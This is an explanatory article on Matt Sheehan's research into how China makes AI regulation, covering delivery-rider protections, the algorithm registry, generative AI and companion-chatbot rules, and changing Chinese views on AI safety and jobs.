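# Matt Sheehan on how China makes AI regulation and how its views on AI safety are changing

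## Who is Matt Sheehan, and how does he study China?

Matt Sheehan is an American researcher who studies how China develops and governs artificial intelligence. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and co-directs its China AI Initiative, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*. His best-known work is on Chinese regulation. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) started from finished rules and worked back to the people and events behind them. He pictures the process that produces these rules as a "policy funnel".

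Sheehan knew almost nothing about China until a summer job took him to Beijing halfway through college, he recalled in *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, an April 2026 Differentiated Understanding podcast interview with Grace Shao. After graduating he moved to Xi'an, taught English, studied Chinese and worked his way into journalism, eventually becoming the first China correspondent of the *WorldPost*, a publication linked to the *Huffington Post*. He lived mostly in China from 2010 to 2016, a period that included Xi Jinping's rise to power. The favorite pieces from that time that he lists in *About Matt* have little to do with technology. One follows workers on a 39-hour journey home for the Lunar New Year, and another tells of a villager who confessed to murder under torture and spent five years in prison before a court overturned the conviction.

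Back in California in 2016, he began a book on the state's ties with China, and its technology chapters kept growing. He also helped Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, with the book *AI Superpowers*, and joined MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank. From 2017 to 2020 he mostly compared Chinese and American AI capabilities. He turned to regulation in 2021, when Beijing began issuing rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He describes the move as a bet that China's domestic rules would matter well beyond its borders if the country stayed at or near the frontier of AI.

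### *The Transpacific Experiment*

Sheehan's book, subtitled *How China and California Collaborate and Compete for Our Future*, came out in August 2019. It covers six kinds of exchange: Chinese students at Californian universities, technology, Hollywood, green investment, real estate, and the local politics of new immigrants. In an interview that month, Asia Society's *China and California* (2019), he called these ties "the largest experiment we've ever run in grassroots superpower diplomacy". Presidents and their envoys had once conducted the relationship at a distance, while American companies shipped goods from Chinese factories, but it had since moved into schools, neighborhoods and startups. He found a similar pattern in all six fields. After the 2008 financial crisis, Californian institutions badly wanted money, and Chinese families and companies had it. High hopes gave way to local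 resentment over university places and house prices, and then Washington intervened.

The case closest to Sheehan's later work is Li Zhifei, a machine-learning researcher. Sheehan described Li's career in *Silicon Valley’s China Paradox* (2017), a MacroPolo essay that preceded the book. Li graduated from a Chinese university, worked through the dot-com boom of the early 2000s, earned a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins and spent two years at Google on machine translation. In 2012 he founded Mobvoi, a speech-recognition company in Beijing, with venture capital from both countries and a team that included former Google and Microsoft staff. In a piece now hosted by the magazine Noema, Sheehan reported from inside the company that some of Li's colleagues had gone to America to build skills for a return they had long planned, while others had slowly come to feel that small cultural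 gaps were holding them back.

Mobvoi built a Chinese counterpart to Siri and an operating system for smartwatches. The operating system filled a gap left by the Chinese government's block on Google. Fortune (2015) reported that Google had nonetheless taken a minority stake in Mobvoi, and Sheehan described the deal as Google's first direct investment in a Chinese startup. Mobvoi's app store then stood in for Google's own smartwatch store in China. In 2016, the company began selling watches in the United States after raising $2 million on Kickstarter.

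Sheehan calls this pattern "Silicon Valley's China paradox". Engineers, investors and ideas crossed the Pacific in record numbers, yet China had banned or outcompeted almost every American consumer internet company, and Chinese companies had mostly failed in America. In a talk that the East-West Center summarized, he dated this phase to 2014–2017. Many people expected companies to eventually move freely too. By the time the book appeared, he thought the opposite was happening. In *The Transpacific Experiment*, an interview for the *Diplomat* (Kuo 2019), he cited blocked investments, restricted student visas and closed research collaborations as signs.

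He concluded that closeness had produced both cooperation and friction, and that cutting all ties would make the United States neither safer nor richer. He wanted vigilance toward the Chinese government and continued engagement with Chinese people and institutions. He also partly blamed California. He told Kuo that the state had underinvested in public universities, affordable housing and blue-collar industry, which made Chinese money hard to refuse, and that it had done too little to make sure ordinary residents benefited from that money.

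Reviewers liked the people in the book more than its conclusions. Two of them singled out the chapter on Rex Parris, the Republican mayor of Lancaster, a struggling city in Los Angeles County, who courted the Chinese electric-vehicle maker BYD. The company bought an empty motorhome factory there in 2013 and expanded it roughly fivefold, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *A tour through the BYD electric bus plant in California*. But *Booklist* (2019), in The World of Chinese, a magazine Sheehan had once contributed to, complained that he raised pressing questions and then declined to answer them. China Books Review's *People's Republic of California* was more critical. Its reviewer thought he had detailed the compromises Hollywood and Silicon Valley made for access to China without drawing the obvious lesson about the danger to free societies, and had said too little about how censorship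 on the messaging app WeChat shapes what new American citizens read. Kirkus Reviews' *The Transpacific Experiment* was kinder, and noted that he expected China and California to go on influencing each other for decades.

The complaint that the book lacks prescriptions is mostly fair. Sheehan did offer some elsewhere. His 2017 essay advised against shutting Chinese technology companies out of America as retaliation and recommended "patient confidence" in American openness. But a position "somewhere in the middle" gives a policymaker little help in deciding which investment to block or which laboratory partnership to allow.

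The corporate ties Sheehan had described later weakened. Google announced an AI research center in China in 2017, but according to a note it later added to the announcement (Google, 2017), it disbanded the center two years afterward and does no AI research in China. Sheehan (2020) wrote that by late 2020, Silicon Valley's unease about Chinese censorship had grown into fear of surveillance technology, particularly its use in the mass internment of Uyghurs. The movement of people proved much more durable, and Sheehan had data on it.

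### The Global AI Talent Tracker

In *Excerpt from The Transpacific Experiment*, Sheehan rejected the question of whether China or the United States "leads" in AI. He proposed comparing their researchers, data, chips, companies and government policy separately. Researchers were the easiest to count, and in June 2020 he and Ishan Banerjee published the Global AI Talent Tracker. They sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about one paper in five, and recorded where each had studied and now worked. They used the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin.

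American institutions employed nearly 60% of these researchers, about six times as many as Chinese institutions did. But China was the largest source of them, at 29%, and more than half of that group worked in the United States. Of those from China who had finished graduate school in America, 88% had stayed, according to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). Sheehan and Banerjee estimated that if the United States expelled every researcher of Chinese origin and they all returned to China, the American lead over China in top researchers would shrink by two-thirds.

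The Paulson Institute repeated the study using the 2022 conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported that China's share of researchers by origin had risen to 47%, and that more of them were working in China. Chinese institutions now employed 28% of the sample, and American institutions employed 42%.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the 100 people of Chinese origin in the original sample who had worked at American institutions in 2019. After years of visa delays, collapsed espionage prosecutions and a pandemic, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. One of the 10 was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. His path resembles Li Zhifei's. Mobvoi's managers used to speak of their "Google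 DNA", but the borrowing now also goes from China to the United States, where startups have been building products on Moonshot's Kimi models.

The 87% figure covers only people who had already settled in America by 2019, so it gives no information about students who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang acknowledge this and suspect that America is attracting fewer new arrivals. A conference sample also misses research that companies choose not to publish. Kyle Chan still used the figures in testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, arguing that Chinese laboratories have real research strength and do not merely copy American models.

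### His evidence and its limits

Since 2021, Sheehan has relied mainly on Chinese-language policy documents to study regulation, which has nothing as easy to count as conference papers. To understand these documents, a reader has to know who issued them.

The Communist Party stands above the government. Its Central Committee, about two hundred full members drawn from the senior leadership, approves the broad direction that ministries follow. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, heads the government and issued the 2017 national AI plan. People with inside knowledge told Sheehan that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which promotes research, had largely drafted that plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the use of technology in industry.

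China's leadership created the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, in 2014, largely to control political content online. The CAC has close links to the party's propaganda department and led the work on the binding AI rules of 2021 to 2023. Sheehan calls it the "bad cop" of technology policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which grew out of the old state planning apparatus, steers the wider economy and funds projects, including computing facilities.

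Sheehan's account of how the NDRC entered AI policy is a good example of his reasoning. He was told that in 2023 and into 2024, when the economy was weak and ChatGPT had exposed a gap with America, the top leaders decided that the CAC's emphasis on control needed balancing and asked the NDRC to coordinate. He has no document containing that instruction, but the signatures on published regulations fit what he heard. Several ministries usually co-sign a Chinese regulation, and the NDRC, which had not signed AI regulations before 2023, then began to appear second on the list. An economic planning body might also have joined simply because generative AI had become economically important. Sheehan is "pretty confident" of the story and admits that the details remain secret.

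Much of the rest of Sheehan's work is close reading. For *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, he translated the whole speech and added 29 notes, reasoning that the party chooses such words carefully. The word *anquan* means either safety or security depending on context, and he warns that a reader who takes every use of it as concern about catastrophic AI risk will badly misjudge Chinese policy. Even a correct reading shows only what officials were willing to publish, not whether anyone enforces a provision, and he describes the safety work inside Chinese companies as "quite opaque".

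Sheehan reads state media for changes in official attention. One article he noticed in 2026 argued that AI must be controllable and that people's anxiety about AI must be controlled too. The article is decent evidence that officials worry about public anxiety, but a poor measure of how many people are anxious. Shao raised a related objection in the interview. She said the fear of losing work to AI that Sheehan had been tracking belonged to a fairly elite group, since she estimated that only about 30% of Chinese workers do knowledge work. Sheehan partly agreed. He distinguishes the number of jobs AI will actually destroy from the fear of losing them, and thinks the government responds to both.

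Sheehan's conversations with Chinese policy advisers and company staff can correct what he finds in print. More than one adviser told him that a dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan, which he had missed when it happened, set off official concern about jobs. But his sources are mostly unnamed, and they are all willing to talk to an American researcher. He gauges their seriousness by asking for detail, because a person who can offer only slogans about keeping humans in control has probably not thought much about the problem. This test is better at detecting ignorance than insincerity, since a well-briefed official could explain in detail a safeguard that nobody applies.

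Finally, he runs small surveys. He asks American and Chinese AI policy specialists to rank a list of risks, then discusses the results with both groups. In early 2024, the Chinese specialists ranked job losses sixth out of seven. About a year later, some of them told him that their thinking had changed. He calls these exercises informal and compares them to focus groups. The participants are not a random sample of Chinese experts and do not represent the public, and the officials who make the final decisions may rank the same risks quite differently.

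## How does China make AI regulation, according to Sheehan?

In 2018 Xi Jinping said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but he left the details to others. Many foreign observers assume that he decides what China's AI rules contain because he has concentrated so much power in his own hands. Sheehan calls this one of the most common misconceptions about Chinese AI policy. Xi does manage some matters closely. For example, he gave feedback on plans for a crackdown on private tutoring and cancelled the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group. State media often credit him with directing policy in other fields, but as of 2023 they had not done so for the AI rules. The rules also lacked the hard line on trade-offs that usually marks his interventions.

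Silence in state media is weak evidence by itself, since Xi could have intervened privately. Sheehan has stronger evidence because he traced provisions to sociologists, journalists, company researchers and mid-level officials. He argues that these people supplied most of the content, while Xi set the general direction and could have stopped anything he disliked.

### Reverse engineering and the policy funnel

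In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) studied the origins of China's first two major AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis. For each term, concept and requirement in the final text, he looked for earlier appearances in state newspapers, academic work, think-tank reports and older rules. Unusual terms are the easiest to trace. For example, "algorithmic recommendation" appeared in state media only once every couple of months between 2014 and 2016, usually in passing. Critical articles multiplied in 2017, which is a fairly good indication of when the party became interested.

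Sheehan generalizes from these searches to a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world events and conditions, such as a new app or a weak economy, create a problem and limit what officials will give up to solve it. Xi's priorities and party ideology shape how officials understand the problem. In the world of ideas, scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks argue over remedies. Party and government bureaucracies then draft the rule and bargain over it. Sheehan warns that the layers are porous and that proposals often "pinball" between them.

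### How delivery riders got into an algorithm rule

Most of the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms concerns what people see online, but Article 20 requires companies that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' rights to pay and rest. They must also improve the algorithms that assign orders and set wages and schedules. The CAC is mainly a censor and has no obvious interest in working hours, so Sheehan looked into where Article 20 came from.

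By 2020 about six million people in China were delivering restaurant meals, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set routes, deadlines and pay, and competition between them shortened the deadlines and lowered the pay. Many riders were rural migrants without proper contracts. Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping and Zheng Guanghai, had surveyed these workers for years, drawing on the work of American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who studies algorithms as a form of culture.

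In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used this research in a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders running red lights and riding against traffic to meet their deadlines. One rider recalled seeing a bus kill another rider at a crossing, and said he didn't stop because his own order was late. The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, and critics replied that this merely moved the burden onto customers. A leading television anchor demanded that the platforms treat workers as people and called for more government oversight.

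The party found the complaint hard to ignore because the exploitation of migrant workers was embarrassing given its professed doctrine. Xi was also promoting "common prosperity", a campaign to narrow the wealth gap that contributed to a crackdown on large technology companies. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told the platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The CAC published its draft regulation in August and signed the final version with three other agencies on December 31.

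Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry prompted the worker protections in Article 20. This makes Article 20 his best-supported case, because he does not have to infer the cause from the order of events alone. His chronology is inconsistent, however, because he lists Article 20 among the additions made between the draft and the final version, then writes that the August draft already contained the protections. On either reading, the protections were in the text within about fifteen months of the outcry.

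The companies responded. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan said in a public filing that it calculated four delivery times and used the longest. Sheehan does not claim that riders' lives improved much. Although the state acted on the riders' grievance, police had also been detaining the leaders of their strikes.

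### Toutiao and Tencent

The rest of the regulation grew out of an older party concern. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, soon replied, without naming the app, that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. The paper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Toutiao did have problems with vulgar content and dubious medical advertising, but Sheehan thinks the party objected mainly to losing control over which stories people saw. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao left that decision to software.

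The deep synthesis regulation began with deepfakes. In February 2019 a video that swapped one actress's face for another's spread across the Chinese internet, and officials started to look for a response. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had large gaming and streaming businesses that stood to gain from AI-generated content. In May 2020 its research institute argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for the whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term Chinese state media had never used. The party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in a December 2020 document, but the CAC's January 2022 draft used Tencent's term in its title and text.

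Sheehan says that how the term got into the draft "remains a mystery". Tencent may have lobbied for it directly, or regulators may have picked up a word already in circulation. The report may also have backfired by leading regulators to broaden the rule. They had been concerned mostly with face swaps, but the final rule covered AI-generated text, images, sound and video. However, they may have been planning a broad rule anyway.

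### From draft to registry

The CAC knew how to police online content but had little technical expertise in AI. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies, universities and government bodies, to set up a committee on the subject. The committee held workshops, drafted an industry pledge on recommendation algorithms and collected examples of deepfake software. Later that year the CAC issued two cruder rules that touched on both technologies. In December 2020 the Central Committee put both technologies on its list of legal problems for the next five years. Sheehan considers this a success for the CAC's campaigning.

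After that, the process is fairly regular. One of the CAC's bureaus writes a draft, sometimes assigning parts of it to outside experts. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, and then to the public for comment. The ministries see the revised text once more before the CAC publishes the final version, which several of them often co-sign. Co-signing seems to give a ministry some bargaining power. When the market regulator, which also enforces antitrust law, joined as a co-signatory of the recommendation-algorithm rules, a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared in the text. Sheehan infers that the regulator asked for it. Most of the process takes place in private, and he pieced this sequence together from outside.

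Sheehan considers the algorithm registry the most important result of the two regulations. A company whose algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file information about it within ten business days of starting the service. The public sees only a short, nontechnical description. A CAC user manual shows that the agency also asks for the training datasets and a security self-assessment, and asks whether the input includes biometric data. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

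Sheehan offers two possible origins for the registry without choosing between them. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for one in 2016 after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The New York directory helps citizens oversee their government, while the Chinese registry mainly helps the government oversee companies.

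Later regulations could reuse the registry, and such reuse is central to the approach that Chinese officials call "small, fast, flexible". Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, explains that regulators quickly issue a series of narrow rules and then refine them, leaving many details to technical standards. The requirement to label AI-generated content developed this way. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* dates it to the 2021 recommendation-algorithm rules, when regulators barely enforced it. His 2024 paper dates it to a November 2019 regulation on online video. The deep synthesis rules then required a digital watermark on all generated content and a visible label wherever the public might be misled, and a 2023 technical standard clarified the watermarking.

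In March 2025 regulators adopted a separate set of labelling measures, which require both visible notices and hidden tags in a file's metadata, and issued a mandatory technical standard alongside them. Both took effect on September 1, 2025, almost six years after the first attempt. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* credits the joint release with fixing a long-standing mismatch between regulations and standards. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* finds the system more demanding on paper than the European Union's transparency rules in several respects, but says it works better in some places than in others.

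### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis regulation. The regulation already covered AI-generated text, but its drafters had been thinking about deepfakes. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and ensure true and accurate outputs. Companies could not meet these requirements if they trained language models on huge amounts of web text.

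In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer write that scholars responded to the draft by holding roundtables and publishing proposed changes, while technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final rule of July 2023 adopted many of the experts' suggestions and was much looser than the draft. The NDRC was its second signatory.

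The final rule still imposed a heavy burden, much of it through technical standards. A draft standard from October 2023 required less than 4 percent of each training dataset to be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, such as ideology, politics, race and gender, to be acceptable. It also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so that a developer couldn't pass the test with a model that refused them all. In practice, companies now test each model on thousands of such questions before release, and it must answer at least 90 percent "correctly".

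Regulators also began to accept a company's registry filing only once they were satisfied with the model, so the registry became much like a licensing system. Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial applications. The process later sped up, and the CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

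Sheehan is less sure whether the NDRC carries out its reported coordinating role directly or through a small committee of several agencies led by an NDRC official, though he guesses it is the committee. He also repeats a story that He Lifeng, the vice premier who ran the NDRC until 2023, became worried about AI's effect on jobs and commissioned a study. Sheehan says this story is "firmly in the realm of rumor" and tells readers to be quite skeptical of the whole account.

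Singer and Sheehan see the softer rule as part of a longer cycle. They argue that Chinese leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel behind and reassert control when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, Beijing invested heavily in AI and regulated it lightly. A crackdown followed, while Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and the economy rebounded to 8.4 percent growth in 2021. ChatGPT then exposed a technological gap just as the economy weakened, with youth unemployment reaching 21.3 percent in June 2023, and regulators eased their approach. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored confidence while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the state of the economy had diverged, and they did not predict which would matter more.

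Their figures for the first period do not quite support that claim. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy grew steadily at around 6.5 percent, yet leaders thought China was behind in AI and kept regulation light. If anything, this suggests that leaders' confidence in China's technology matters more than growth. But three completed periods, one of them dominated by a pandemic, are too few to settle the question.

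### Do the later rules fit?

In the last days of 2025, the CAC published a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) traced the draft's origins. China had long regulated internet and gaming addiction, but Chinese policy discussions of chatbots kept citing an American case, in which a Florida mother sued Character.ai after her teenage son's suicide. No chatbot death in China had received comparable publicity. A Chinese standards body listed dependence on such products as a risk in September 2025, three months before the draft.

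The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. It also required companies to get each user's consent before training models on their chats. Singer and Sheehan considered this the most burdensome provision and a prime candidate for softening or removal. The draft's definition was broad enough to cover almost any chatbot, so they expected a technical standard to settle its scope. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write such standards, had already proposed counting a conversation as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognizes emotions, the results affect its answers, and it shows a structured empathetic style.

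Five agencies issued the final rules on April 10, 2026, effective July 15, according to hrbrmstr (2026), in *China Regulated AI Companions. The West Is Still Debating Whether To Care*. The NDRC was again listed second, after the CAC. ByteDance disabled the custom-agent feature of its chatbot Doubao in response to the rules. The rules protect adults as well as minors, which Just Security considers particularly important because many older people in China live alone or without their children and may be vulnerable to AI companions.

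All this fits the funnel and shows that the real-world event at the start can happen abroad. But almost any regulation would fit a funnel with porous layers and no fixed order, so the model is mostly useful for helping researchers decide where to look.

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. He based this forecast on the history of China's internet regulation, where years of narrow rules had led up to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017.

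No official draft of the comprehensive law appeared, but a group of legal scholars circulated its own, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang), which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates to March 2024. The government put off the comprehensive law during its push for growth and kept amending existing rules. In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law (Xinhua, 2025). The State Council's plan for 2026 promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, but the list of bills in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) includes no AI law. An NDRC official repeated the promise on November 3, 2026, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national law on AI.

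Sheehan was therefore wrong about the timing by at least two years, though he may still be right about the order. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) that China makes rules for separate fields first and will write a unified law when conditions are right. An NDRC official made the November promise, which also fits Sheehan's account of the bureaucracy. But he missed how far a change in the leadership's priorities could delay a project already under way.

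Sheehan also promised a third paper, on the debates behind the generative AI regulation, but no paper presented as the third appears to have followed. His 2025 paper with Singer covers the episode in a few paragraphs, without tracing individual provisions as he had done for Article 20. The gap matters because he considers the generative AI rule the most important, and it drew the most open disagreement.

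### Other accounts of the same process

Zhi's description of Chinese rulemaking begins with the "centralized and unified leadership" of the party's Central Committee. That is a standard official phrase, but the early history gives it some support, since the *People's Daily* was attacking Toutiao before the CAC had organized any expert work on algorithms. Sheehan has stronger evidence about how outsiders changed the contents of a rule than about who chose the target, and he agrees that the party's fear of losing control over information started the process.

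Companies also had influence. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* argues that pushing back against the government is a routine part of a compliance manager's job, though foreigners find it oddly hard to imagine that Chinese firms have different interests from the state. It cites an early draft that required developers to keep a blacklist of banned data sources, a requirement that later drafts dropped. This supports Sheehan's account of Tencent and Baidu, and suggests that much of the bargaining is over technical details that few outsiders read.

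The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang stresses how lenient Chinese AI regulation is, whereas Sheehan calls it the most extensive and burdensome in the world and argues that it did not stop China from catching up. Some of his own findings support her view. Regulators watered down the generative AI rule, and the 2025 paper concedes that many earlier provisions, such as the duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But companies waited for months and some abandoned generative AI, which supports Sheehan's view. Zhang and Sheehan may partly be describing different things, since the strictest tests concern political content and a company could face strict censorship with little scrutiny of other harms. Figures on how many models the CAC rejected, and why, would help settle the matter, but Sheehan's figures cover only the services that got through.

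## Does China take the dangers of advanced AI seriously?

In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps someone create a dangerous pathogen or one that its developers can no longer stop. The equivalent Chinese phrase is harder to interpret because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to protecting a model from hackers, keeping politically sensitive material out of its answers, or preventing a disaster. When the context doesn't make the meaning clear, Sheehan translates the word as "safety/security".

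The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. In his notes on Xi's July 2026 speech, Sheehan explains that officials in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of state control over AI technology. In the early 2020s, some documents began to refer explicitly to humans losing control of AI, and officials now also apply the word to industrial systems. "Loss of control" can also mean that AI-powered industrial equipment has malfunctioned. Counting these terms in Chinese documents would therefore reveal little about concern over catastrophic risk. Sheehan looks at who used them, what the surrounding text was about, and what the government did next.

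### The case Sheehan made in 2024

Sheehan (2024) argued in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that worry about catastrophic risk had spread from China's leading computer scientists and was gaining some traction among top policymakers. His earliest major example is a 2021 paper that Gao Wen, the director of a large AI laboratory, wrote with colleagues. They considered an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, that could improve itself. Each improvement might make the next one easier, until an "intelligence explosion" left human abilities far behind. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

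Researchers elsewhere had debated this argument for years. The paper interested Sheehan because Gao advises the government on science and is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's inner leadership.

In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued six ethical norms for AI. One was to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which Sheehan believes was the first use of the now-standard Chinese phrase for the idea. But the norms were not binding and came from a single ministry. The CAC's first binding AI rules, which followed over the next year, required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations" meant to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights.

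ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent. In June 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research center, held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists. The most important Chinese voice was Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work he did in the United States. He returned in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In October 2023, Yao and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. They asked large technology companies to devote a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety.

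The following March, Yao and other Chinese scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines that AI developers should not cross. The head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese startup, signed too. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join a set of international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

Sheehan argues that the eminent scientists who made these statements also influenced the party, because academics fill most government advisory bodies and business leaders have less say in public debate than they do in America. When Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, asked Sheehan how well the party's top leaders understood AI, he replied that "we don't really know". He pointed to circumstantial signs, including a personal letter in which Xi congratulated Yao on twenty years of work in China. Xi evidently respects Yao, but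 he could have written the letter without sharing Yao's fears.

Official statements also became stronger. In October 2023, Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeated the 2021 phrase about human control. A few weeks later, a Chinese vice minister attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI alongside the United States and the European Union. Sheehan gives the signature limited weight because the declaration imposed no new requirements. Chinese officials had also often worried about being excluded from international rulemaking, so they had good reason to sign whether or not they were concerned about the risks.

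He gives more weight to a clause from July 2024. At the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, party leaders asked for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". They did not explain which dangers they meant, so Sheehan inferred this from the clause's position. It is in the national security section, under "public security governance", after provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological threats. AI-generated content comes up in a different section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and said with confidence that they were not referring to censorship.

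His conclusion about censorship is better supported than his conclusion about disasters. The clause comes right after one on cybersecurity, so its drafters may have been thinking of hackers at least as much as of AI that escapes human control. Official commentaries left this unclear. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

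Sheehan left open which risks the party wanted to regulate and how. He suggested watching whether China created or empowered institutions devoted to frontier AI safety. An especially strong signal would be a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, whose core mission was to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

### A safety institute that doesn't test models

In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris, and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and found that it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Its leaders credibly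 claimed to have government support, but the exact relationship was unclear. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua.

CnAISDA therefore only partly meets Sheehan's 2024 test. It gave Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, a more prominent platform. Some of its member institutions test models for answers that might harm China's image and for dangerous abilities, such as advising users on making hazardous chemicals. But Singer and colleagues could not always judge the quality of this work, and they found that CnAISDA had not yet led to substantive domestic safety policy. They suspect that the government backed it largely to secure a place in international discussions, the same motive Sheehan had considered for China's participation at Bletchley.

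Chinese companies have done less safety research than universities. Sheehan noticed in 2024 that they published relatively little, unlike their American competitors. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, suggested in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that this is because Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work in alignment. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A company that thinks this way may take the danger seriously and still spend little on safety research. But its models would then be no safer than American methods allow, and it would depend on American companies to share those methods.

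### Jobs before catastrophes

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a Chinese policy document from September 2025, sorts AI risks by their source. Flaws in models and poor training data create "inherent" risks. Other risks arise when companies build AI into networks and information systems. Misuse can lead to "secondary" risks in the real world and in how people think, and the drafters added that some could be catastrophic. Sheehan and Singer analyzed the framework in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Sheehan thinks the framework made the pairing of inherent and secondary risks prominent, and Xi used the same pairing in his speech ten months later.

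The framework also reflects a rapid change in official thinking about jobs. The 2024 version said vaguely that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment", while the next version described a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

Sheehan's informal surveys, each of about 12 Chinese policy advisers, showed the same change. AI's effect on jobs rose from sixth of seven risks in early 2024 to second in early 2026, when it was nearly tied with misinformation and far ahead of the rest. Catastrophic risk was also on the list, so the 2026 group evidently worried about it much less than about jobs. With so few participants, a few people changing their minds could move a risk several places. Sheehan trusts the result on jobs mainly because policy documents and state media changed at the same time.

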